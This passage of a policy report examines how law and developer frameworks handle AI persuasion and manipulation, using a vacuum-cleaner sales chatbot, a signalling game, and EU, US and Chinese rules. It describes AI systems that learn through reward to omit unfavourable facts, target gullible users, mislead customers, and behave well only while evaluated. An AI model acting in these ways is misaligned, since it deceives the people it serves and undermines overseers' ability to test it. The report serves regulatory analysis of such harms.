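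| Weak students recommended | Professor's payoff if she knows the policy | After 9 recommended students | After 99 | Recruiter's payoff after 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A quarter | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Two fifths | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Half | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The policy that would be best for the professor if the recruiter knew it earns him no more than honesty when she doesn't. If she has seen only nine recommended students, he does better to recommend about a quarter of the weak ones. He then earns about a third less than the 0.67 he could earn from a fully informed recruiter, and she is better off. As she sees more recommended students, he can recommend more of the weak ones.

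Probine and colleagues also tested their approach on a simulated city, where a planner sends safety alerts to visitors. The visitors want to be near the centre but away from any incident, while the planner wants them as far from the incident as possible. When visitors knew the planner's policy, the policy designed for them got its value from four different alerts. The policy designed for visitors with 100 days of experience relied on two, and made the best place to go more obvious. In another of their simulations, policies designed for inexperienced receivers did better at first but worse in the long run, so the sender has to choose between early and long-run performance.

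A sender has a reason to make its policy easy to learn only if receivers won't act without understanding it. The shop gains more from customers who simply trust its chatbot. To learn the policy, receivers also need it to stay the same, and they need to find out the truth every time, even about students the recruiter rejected. Someone who buys one vacuum cleaner every eight years will never collect nine examples to learn from.

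### Disclosure to an auditor

An auditor with access to a shop's records can collect those examples in an afternoon and compare what the chatbot told customers with the information it had, which a customer can't do from a single conversation. Salvi and colleagues note that such systems are difficult to audit without access to their objectives and logs, so an auditor needs information that the public doesn't get.

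| What the sender discloses | What a customer can do with it | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That it is an AI | Little, if she already knew | Check that people notice the label |
| Who pays | Look for advice from someone else | Compare replies about the sponsor's products with replies about rivals' |
| What it earns reward for | Guess which claims to distrust | Compare the stated reward with the one used in training |
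| Its signalling policy | Decide when to follow the advice | Estimate the real policy from many conversations |

OpenAI has said that advertising in ChatGPT will not alter the chatbot's replies, according to Inside Retail. A user can't check this from one reply, but an auditor could ask the chatbot the same questions with and without the advertising system and compare the answers. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit, because a company may misreport its purpose.

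An audit helps a customer only if she sees the results, or the chatbot is changed, before she buys. It also exposes private conversations to another reader. If the auditor only confirms that the sender's description of its policy is true, the sender may get all the benefit. For example, a professor who can't make a binding promise gets nothing from recruiters who reason about his motives. Once an auditor confirms that he recommends only half of the weak students, the recruiters start hiring and he gets 2/3 per student, but the recruiters still get 0.

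The auditor can do more for recruiters by setting a standard. Suppose she certifies only professors who recommend at most a quarter of their weak students, and recruiters ignore letters from professors she hasn't certified. A professor earns 1/2 per student if he is certified and nothing otherwise, so he meets the standard, and the recruiter gains 1/6.

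## What do laws and developers' policies require, and what do they miss?

A law can set a standard that senders have to meet, which would help every customer as the auditor helped the recruiters. The EU has banned some kinds of manipulation by AI systems since February 2025. China and several US states have passed narrower rules for chatbots that form emotional relationships with their users. Most of these laws would not cover the vacuum-cleaner chatbot, because the losses it causes are small or because it sells things rather than offering companionship. Ordinary consumer law is more likely to restrict it.

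### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, bans harmful manipulation in Article 5(1)(a). The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* break the ban down into four conditions, which must all hold:

- Somebody places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. The ban covers both the *provider*, who develops the system, and the *deployer*, who uses it.
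- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. They must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, and lead her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to her or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

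The ban also requires a plausible causal link from the technique, through the decision, to the harm. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the fines are high, the Commission wants authorities to read the ban narrowly. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means. No fine under Article 5(1)(a) appears to have become public by early October 2026.

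The ban is broader than the Commission's 2021 proposal, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes. That proposal covered only subliminal techniques intended to distort behaviour, and only physical or psychological harm. It would not have banned a chatbot that persuaded people to give away their savings.

### The shopping assistant under Article 5

The shop uses the chatbot, so the first condition holds. The second is less clear, because everything the chatbot says is true. The European Commission describes deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information. It also notes that, under EU consumer law, accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a way that distorts the customer's decision. Praising the suction and leaving out the battery would probably qualify. It might also count as *misdirection*, drawing attention to one thing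 so that people don't notice another, which the Commission lists among the subliminal techniques. A chatbot that said little about the cleaner and never mentioned the battery would be a harder case, since it would withhold information without presenting anything misleading.

The third condition probably holds. The distortion counts even if nobody at the shop intended it. The Commission says an informed decision requires knowing the relevant information, including the risks and benefits of each option. In the invented figures from the start, 40 in 100 customers bought the cleaner when nobody mentioned the battery, and 10 in 100 bought it after hearing about the battery. So around 30 of every 40 buyers who weren't told would have turned the cleaner down if they had known about the battery.

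Authorities normally ask how the average person in the targeted group would probably react. The Commission models this test on consumer law, which doesn't require authorities to show that any particular percentage of customers changed their minds. If a system tailors its messages so closely that the average person's reaction isn't very informative, authorities can consider its effect on specific individuals instead.

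The case probably fails on the fourth condition, that the harm be significant. The Commission suggests judging this by how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. The customer is annoyed that her vacuum cleaner needs recharging halfway round the flat, but she hasn't lost her savings, and EU law generally gives online buyers 14 days to withdraw from a purchase.

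The same omission could be illegal if the chatbot sold investments. If it learned to leave out the risks, and a customer lost most of her pension as a result, all four conditions could hold. The two cases would differ in how serious the harm was, even though both chatbots had learned in the same way to leave out information.

The Commission contrasts manipulation with *lawful persuasion*, which explains the system's objectives and provides relevant and accurate information. The quiet chatbot falls well short of this description, but it is illegal only if the four conditions also hold. According to the Act's preamble, advertising isn't manipulative in itself.

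### Vulnerable people and ordinary consumers

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also applies only if there is significant harm, but the system need not impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, because people in these groups may already find it harder to protect themselves.

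The list of groups is closed. The European Commission explains that loneliness isn't on it, since anybody can be lonely, though exploiting loneliness might still fall under Article 5(1)(a). Gullibility isn't on the list either, but the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to target simulated users who seemed gullible. Reward training teaches a system to use whatever predicts a useful reaction, which may not match any category that legislators had in mind.

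Consumer law has a much lower threshold than the AI Act: the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive doesn't require significant harm. It bans misleading and aggressive practices, including misleading omissions of important information, that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision she wouldn't otherwise have taken. A chatbot that stays quiet about a short battery life is therefore more likely to break this directive than the AI Act. An authority would have to decide whether an average customer needs to know about the battery life, and most people would think so.

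### Transparency duties and the code for large models

Article 50 of the AI Act requires transparency whether or not an AI system causes harm. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that computers can detect. Deployers must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

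These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the Commission has published guidelines on the transparency duties and that there is a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, the law that created the extra time, also delayed the rules for high-risk systems, banned further practices and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

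The shop therefore has to tell customers that they are talking to an AI system, but Article 50 doesn't require it to reveal that the system earns reward for sales. In the experiments on disclosure, this kind of label barely affected persuasion. The European Commission points out that a labelled chatbot can still break the ban on manipulation if it meets the ban's other conditions.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, covers manipulation by the most capable models. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with *systemic risk*. Signatories have to assess four specified risks: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.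 Developers set the levels of risk they will accept. If a model exceeds them, they have to add safeguards or else restrict, withhold or withdraw it.

The code could apply to the developer of a large model that a shop builds on, but not to a shop that trains a small open model. It also covers a model's capacity to distort the beliefs of whole populations, which is a poor fit for a chatbot that has learned to increase profits by not mentioning one thing.

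### Companion chatbots in the United States

American states have mostly regulated *companion chatbots*, which keep up a relationship with the user over many conversations. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires operators to disclose that a companion is not human at the start and at least every three hours. If operators know that a user is under 18, or aim the chatbot at minors, they must repeat the disclosure every hour and take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques".

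The law gives eight examples of these techniques:

- prompting the user to come back for emotional support or companionship;
- giving excessive praise to foster attachment or prolong use;
- imitating a romantic partner;
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave;
- promoting isolation from family or friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot;
- encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults;
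- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the minor needs to return often;
- asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them.

Such a list is easier to apply than a general ban on manipulation. A parent can read a transcript and see that a chatbot pleaded with her son not to log off, without having to prove that he was harmed or that his judgement was impaired. But the list doesn't cover leaving out an important fact, or most of what a persuasive chatbot does to adults.

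This law probably doesn't cover the vacuum-cleaner chatbot, because it excludes customer-service bots unless they sustain a relationship and produce replies that are likely to stir emotions. But IAPP's *A View from DC* warns that the definition of a companion is broad, and that companies using friendly chatbots to build brand loyalty may have to comply. If the shop gave its chatbot a memory and a warm personality, the law would require it to remind adult customers every three hours that it isn't human, but would not protect them from its sales tactics.

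Oregon passed a similar law, SB 1546, which takes effect on the same day, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that California's companion law has no comparable restrictions on manipulative engagement. California, Maine, New Jersey and Utah also have broader disclosure rules for chatbots, according to National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026).

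### China's rules on human-like AI services

China's rules protect adults as well as children. Five government bodies published the *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures forbid providers from pushing users, through emotional manipulation or other means, into unreasonable decisions that damage their rights and interests. They also ban inducing dependency or addiction, damaging users' real relationships, and excessively catering to users, which is close to sycophancy.

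Providers also may not design the service to replace real social interaction, control users' psychology or cause addiction. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not keep talking to make her stay. Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual family members.

Providers must assess the safety of a service before launching it and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and send the results to the provincial authorities. The fines are small compared with the EU's. They range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases or when a provider refuses to correct a violation, and can reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation endangers life and health and has harmful consequences. A large company could easily afford these fines, but the authorities can also order it to stop providing the service.

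The measures exclude customer service, question answering and work assistants that don't involve ongoing emotional interaction, so they don't cover the vacuum-cleaner chatbot either. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, by the Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), criticises the measures for unclear definitions, uncertainty about who has to comply, and too simple a test of who is vulnerable. It argues that the rules should take users' mental condition into account. An article in Just Security argues that the US should follow China in treating emotional dependency as a risk for users of all ages.

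The table compares how these rules would treat the quiet chatbot.

| Rule | In force | Whom it protects | Harm required | Quiet vacuum-cleaner chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Since February 2025 | Everyone | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Probably legal |
| EU transparency duties, Article 50 | Since August 2026 | Everyone | None | Has to identify itself as an AI |
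| EU consumer law | Already in force | Consumers | None beyond a likely effect on a decision | Probably illegal |
| Washington's HB 2225 | From January 2027 | Users of companions, especially minors | None for the duties themselves | Probably not covered |
| China's Interim Measures | Since July 2026 | Users of companion services | Harm to rights and interests, for emotional manipulation | Not covered |

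### What developers measure

Developers of the largest models have their own frameworks, which set out what they test before a release and how they will respond to the results. Developers differ on whether these frameworks should cover persuasion.

Google DeepMind has an exploratory *critical capability level* for harmful manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes it as a way to track models that somebody could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company measures propensity and efficacy with the methods from the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, and has applied them to Gemini 3 Pro. It has released the materials so that others can run the same studies. Under the company's general rules, a model that reaches a critical level needs a safety review before external launch. King doesn't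 say what score would put a model at the manipulation level, or what safeguards would follow.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities and barred OpenAI from releasing a model that scored above "medium" after safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories. It said it would handle the risk through its usage policies, which restrict political manipulation, and by investigating misuse such as influence operations. OpenAI can therefore act against a user if it finds manipulation, but the framework no longer treats a high persuasion score as a reason to hold back a model.

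The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no threshold for persuasion because the company judged that the capability wasn't well enough understood. Anthropic instead addresses manipulation through principles for its models' behavior. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 requires them to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not to manipulate users against their own interests, even if the business deploying the model asks for it. This addresses the vacuum-cleaner problem more directly than a capability threshold would, because it concerns whose interests the chatbot serves. But the principles don't measure manipulation, and breaking them doesn't automatically stop a release.

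OpenAI had a reasonable argument for its change. A capability threshold works best when a dangerous ability is rare and a model either has it or doesn't. Persuasion is a matter of degree, with no obvious score at which a model goes from useful to dangerous, and today's models already outperform professional canvassers. But the experiments with people show that developers can measure persuasion fairly well, and a company that doesn't have to act on the results has less reason to collect them.

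These frameworks also test a model before a shop gets it, so a model could pass every test and then learn to keep quiet about batteries once the shop rewards it for sales.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

The European Commission reads Article 5's ban on "purposefully manipulative" techniques as covering systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, even though the phrase seems to require a person with a purpose. On its reading, the purpose can lie in what the technique objectively aims at. Citing Carroll and colleagues, the Commission says that systems may learn manipulative techniques from examples in their training data, or because such techniques "game" human feedback. It also recognises that a system may learn to deceive simply because this improves its performance, which fairly describes the vacuum-cleaner chatbot.

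One of its examples is a well-being chatbot meant to encourage healthy habits that exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies even to a well-meaning provider if it could reasonably have expected serious harm and took no suitable precautions.

Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt, as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures against significant harm that is reasonably likely. Similarly, a system that occasionally makes things up may not count as deceptive if the provider has warned users and added safeguards. It is hard to say when learned behaviour is incidental. The quiet chatbot's silence isn't a random error, since sales reinforced it. The Commission asks what a provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen, so it may not be enough for a shop to say it had no idea. After the experiments by Williams,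 Liang and their colleagues, it is hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen this effect of rewarding sales or approval.

Washington's law is less clear about whether it covers learned behaviour. Three of its eight examples refer to praise, outputs or statements "designed" to have some effect, such as fostering attachment or discouraging breaks. Suppose an AI companion is rewarded for long conversations and learns to flatter teenagers. A court could count the flattery as designed because someone designed the reward that led to it, or could find that the example doesn't apply. The examples of simulated guilt and secrecy from parents don't use the word "designed", so they would cover learned behaviour more easily.

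Responsibility can also be unclear when several companies are involved. One company may develop a model, another adapt it for online shops, and a third choose to reward it for sales. The EU ban applies to providers and deployers within their respective responsibilities, but each can blame the others. The company that chose the reward can best foresee what the chatbot will learn, and the developer of the original model may never hear about the choice. This is an argument for placing most of the responsibility on whoever sets the reward, unless the developer sold the model for that purpose.

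### Many small harms

Suppose 30,000 customers buy a vacuum cleaner only because the chatbot didn't mention the battery, and each loses €100 in value, for a total of €3 million. The European Commission lists the number of people affected and cumulative effects among the factors that make harm significant. But it also states that the effects on each individual should be material and significant. One investor who lost €100,000 would therefore have a stronger case under Article 5 than all 30,000 customers.

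The threshold is sensible, because without it every pushy advertisement by an AI system could attract one of the largest fines in EU law. Consumer law also covers much of the gap, since it doesn't require significant harm. But somebody has to notice the pattern first, and a customer who is €100 worse off is unlikely to investigate, or even to know that the chatbot treated thousands of others the same way.

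Harms to beliefs are harder to fit under the ban. The Commission says the ban protects how people form opinions and beliefs, but the main harms it lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic. It treats wider harm to society as something that may add to these. A chatbot that leaves a million voters slightly misinformed about a tax proposal may cause none of the main harms. Consumer law doesn't help because the voters aren't buying anything. The EU's regulation on political advertising requires disclosure and restricts targeting based on personal data, but it doesn't require the message to be accurate.

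### An AI agent as the receiver

These laws are written for cases where the receiver is a person. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act protects the informed decisions of "a person or a group of persons". Washington's law defines a user as a natural person, and China's measures concern people's emotional interaction with AI. If the customer sends an AI agent to buy her vacuum cleaner, the shop's chatbot distorts the agent's behaviour rather than a person's.

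She might still be protected if the agent only makes a recommendation, because the chatbot misleads the agent, the agent passes on the mistake, and her own decision suffers. This argument is weaker if the agent buys the cleaner without asking her, because she then makes no decision about it to distort. She could argue that her decision was to trust the agent with her money, but the shop didn't influence that decision.

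Older laws probably cover the crudest tricks. A restaurant that invents awards to attract shopping agents would usually publish the same claims to people, so it could break consumer law. Text that only agents can see would be a harder case. So would a seller who exploits an agent's habit of taking the first offer, because the seller makes no false claim and the agent's developer could have corrected the habit. In that case, it may make more sense to hold the developer responsible for how well its agent protects the customer.

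IAPP's *China's New AI Rules* describes how China has begun to regulate AI agents as well as human-like services. A simple fix for other countries would be to treat deceiving a person's AI agent as deceiving that person, much as the law often treats what a human agent knows as known to the person they represent. Courts would then have to decide what it means to mislead a system that has no beliefs in the ordinary sense. They could avoid that problem with a test based on behaviour, such as whether the agent would have chosen differently if it had been given the missing fact.

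### A duty of loyalty to the user

Some reformers want to regulate the relationship between sender and receiver instead of particular techniques. A *duty of loyalty* would bar an AI system's operator from using the system against the interests of the person it advises. Lawyers, doctors and trustees have similar duties. The American legal scholars Richards and Hartzog proposed one in 2021 for companies that hold people's data.

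This duty would cover the shop's chatbot that didn't tell the customer about the battery. The chatbot had the information, the customer would have wanted it, and a loyal adviser would have told her. Nobody would have to decide whether silence is a technique or whether €100 is significant harm. The duty would also apply to tricks that nobody has thought of yet.

The main objection is that a shop assistant works for the shop. Customers expect a seller to favour its own products, and a duty to recommend a rival's better vacuum cleaner would be absurd. Companies also owe duties to their shareholders, which can conflict with a duty to customers. Khan and Pozen stressed this conflict in 2019 when they criticised similar proposals for online platforms. A weaker duty, to weigh the customer's interests equally with the shop's, might achieve little, because in the letter game the professor preferred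 to be honest only when the recruiter's payoff counted for more than his own.

The duty seems more workable if it applies only to systems that present themselves as advisers or act for the user, such as a personal assistant, a therapy chatbot or a shopping agent. An openly commercial chatbot would have a narrower duty not to mislead. Companies would then have a reason to call all their systems sales tools, but customers would at least be told which kind they were using.

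### Audits of training objectives

An auditor can't easily discover what a chatbot intends, but she could examine what people chose to reward it for. This could catch a dangerous incentive before the chatbot learned anything from it. It would also cover manipulation that nobody intended, because the auditor wouldn't need to find someone to blame. For example, if a shop rewarded its chatbot only for sales, she could ask why returned goods didn't count.

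China's safety assessments are the closest existing requirement. According to Latham & Watkins, they cover training data, users in extreme distress, how long people use the service and how the provider protects minors. The list doesn't specifically mention what the system is rewarded for, so regulators could improve the assessment by adding a question about that.

Auditing a system's objective can miss manipulation, because an objective that looks harmless can still produce it. Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants with a reward for customer satisfaction, which most auditors would have approved, and the assistants learned to mislead. An audit can also raise a false alarm, because an incentive to manipulate doesn't always lead to manipulation. Modern reward models are large neural networks, so an auditor can't tell what they reward by reading them, and would also have to test the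 trained system after every update. Testing can fail too, as in the European Commission's example of a system that learns to recognise evaluations and behaves well until they are over.

Companies also object that their objectives are trade secrets. This is a reason to keep the audit confidential, but not a strong reason to skip it, since tax inspectors and drug regulators routinely see secret information.

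### Liability for effects

A legislator could also make companies pay for the harm their systems cause, regardless of technique or objective. A company would then have a financial reason to find out what its chatbot had learned.

It is hard to prove that the chatbot's silence caused a particular customer's purchase. Of 40 customers who bought the cleaner without hearing about the battery, 30 wouldn't have bought it if they had known and 10 would have, but nobody can tell which customers are which. A court that asks whether the silence more likely than not caused a purchase would say yes for all 40, because the probability for each is 75%. If the silence had raised sales only from 30 to 40 in every 100 customers, a quarter of the buyers would have been misled into buying, but none of them could win, because the probability for each would be 25%.

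Courts could avoid this all-or-nothing result by calculating the damage to customers as a group. They would have to compare these customers with others who did hear about the battery, and usually only the company has the data. A law could require the company to keep and share records, or could let a court assume that any missing data would have hurt the company's case.

Liability for any change in beliefs would also go too far, because it would apply even when a chatbot talked people out of a bad purchase. The law has to tie liability to harm, misleading information or both, which brings back some of the questions about definitions that liability was supposed to avoid.

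Existing liability law covers only part of the problem. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes evidence easier to obtain. But it compensates people only for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damaged property or data, so a customer whose only loss is the money spent on the wrong vacuum cleaner can't claim under it.

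Washington's new law on AI companion chatbots lets private individuals sue, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. It classifies any violation as an unfair or deceptive act, so claimants don't have to prove that separately. They still have to show that the violation injured their business or property, so a teenager's emotional dependence on a chatbot may not be enough. Before the governor signed the law, a business coalition objected to private lawsuits, writing to him that letting courts define the standards case by case would create uncertainty for companies trying to comply, according to Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026).

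### Limits on what systems learn about human weaknesses

In 2025, Skladany proposed limiting the training data from which AI systems learn about human weaknesses. A system can't use knowledge it doesn't have, so this approach wouldn't depend on the receiver noticing manipulation or an authority proving it in a particular conversation.

Keeping knowledge of human weakness out of a model would be very hard, because it appears in novels, advertisements, court records and arguments between couples as well as in psychology textbooks. The same knowledge also helps a chatbot comfort someone who is grieving or warn them about a scam. A model without it might be less manipulative, but it would probably also be worse at understanding people.

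More importantly, a system can learn to manipulate from reward, without having read any examples. The senders in the letter game had read nothing, yet some of them learned to recommend weak students as often as the recruiter would tolerate. The vacuum-cleaner chatbot likewise needed only its sales results to learn from. Filtering the training text might reduce the manipulation that systems learn by imitation, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to manipulate.

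Limits on data about individual users look more practical. A chatbot can single out a credulous customer only if it has information that identifies her as one, and a company can control which profiles and past conversations the chatbot receives. China's measures already require separate consent before a provider trains a model on sensitive personal information from users' conversations. But limits like these don't stop a chatbot from detecting credulity in a customer's replies during the chat, and they also make it harder to give honest personal advice.

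### The objection from free expression

All of these proposals restrict what somebody may communicate, and the objection to such restrictions is strongest in politics. A government that banned manipulative campaign messages would have to decide which ways of persuading voters are legitimate, including those its critics use. An appeal to fear may be manipulative or a fair warning about a frightening policy. People also have an interest in hearing arguments, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

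This objection is especially strong under American law, though more for politics than for commerce. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, so a rule against hiding a cleaner's short battery life would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge. A rule against persuading voters with true but one-sided facts would be unlikely to survive. Courts also haven't settled how far chatbots' replies count as protected speech. In a 2025 case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined, at that early stage, to hold that a companion chatbot's output was speech.

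Some proposals are riskier than others. Auditing what a system is rewarded for and limiting personal data don't require anyone to judge the content of a message. A duty of loyalty depends on the relationship between sender and receiver, so it would apply to a chatbot's advice regardless of its political opinion. Liability for changing people's beliefs is the most dangerous proposal, because a company could reduce its legal risk by making its chatbot avoid any subject on which someone might later regret being persuaded.
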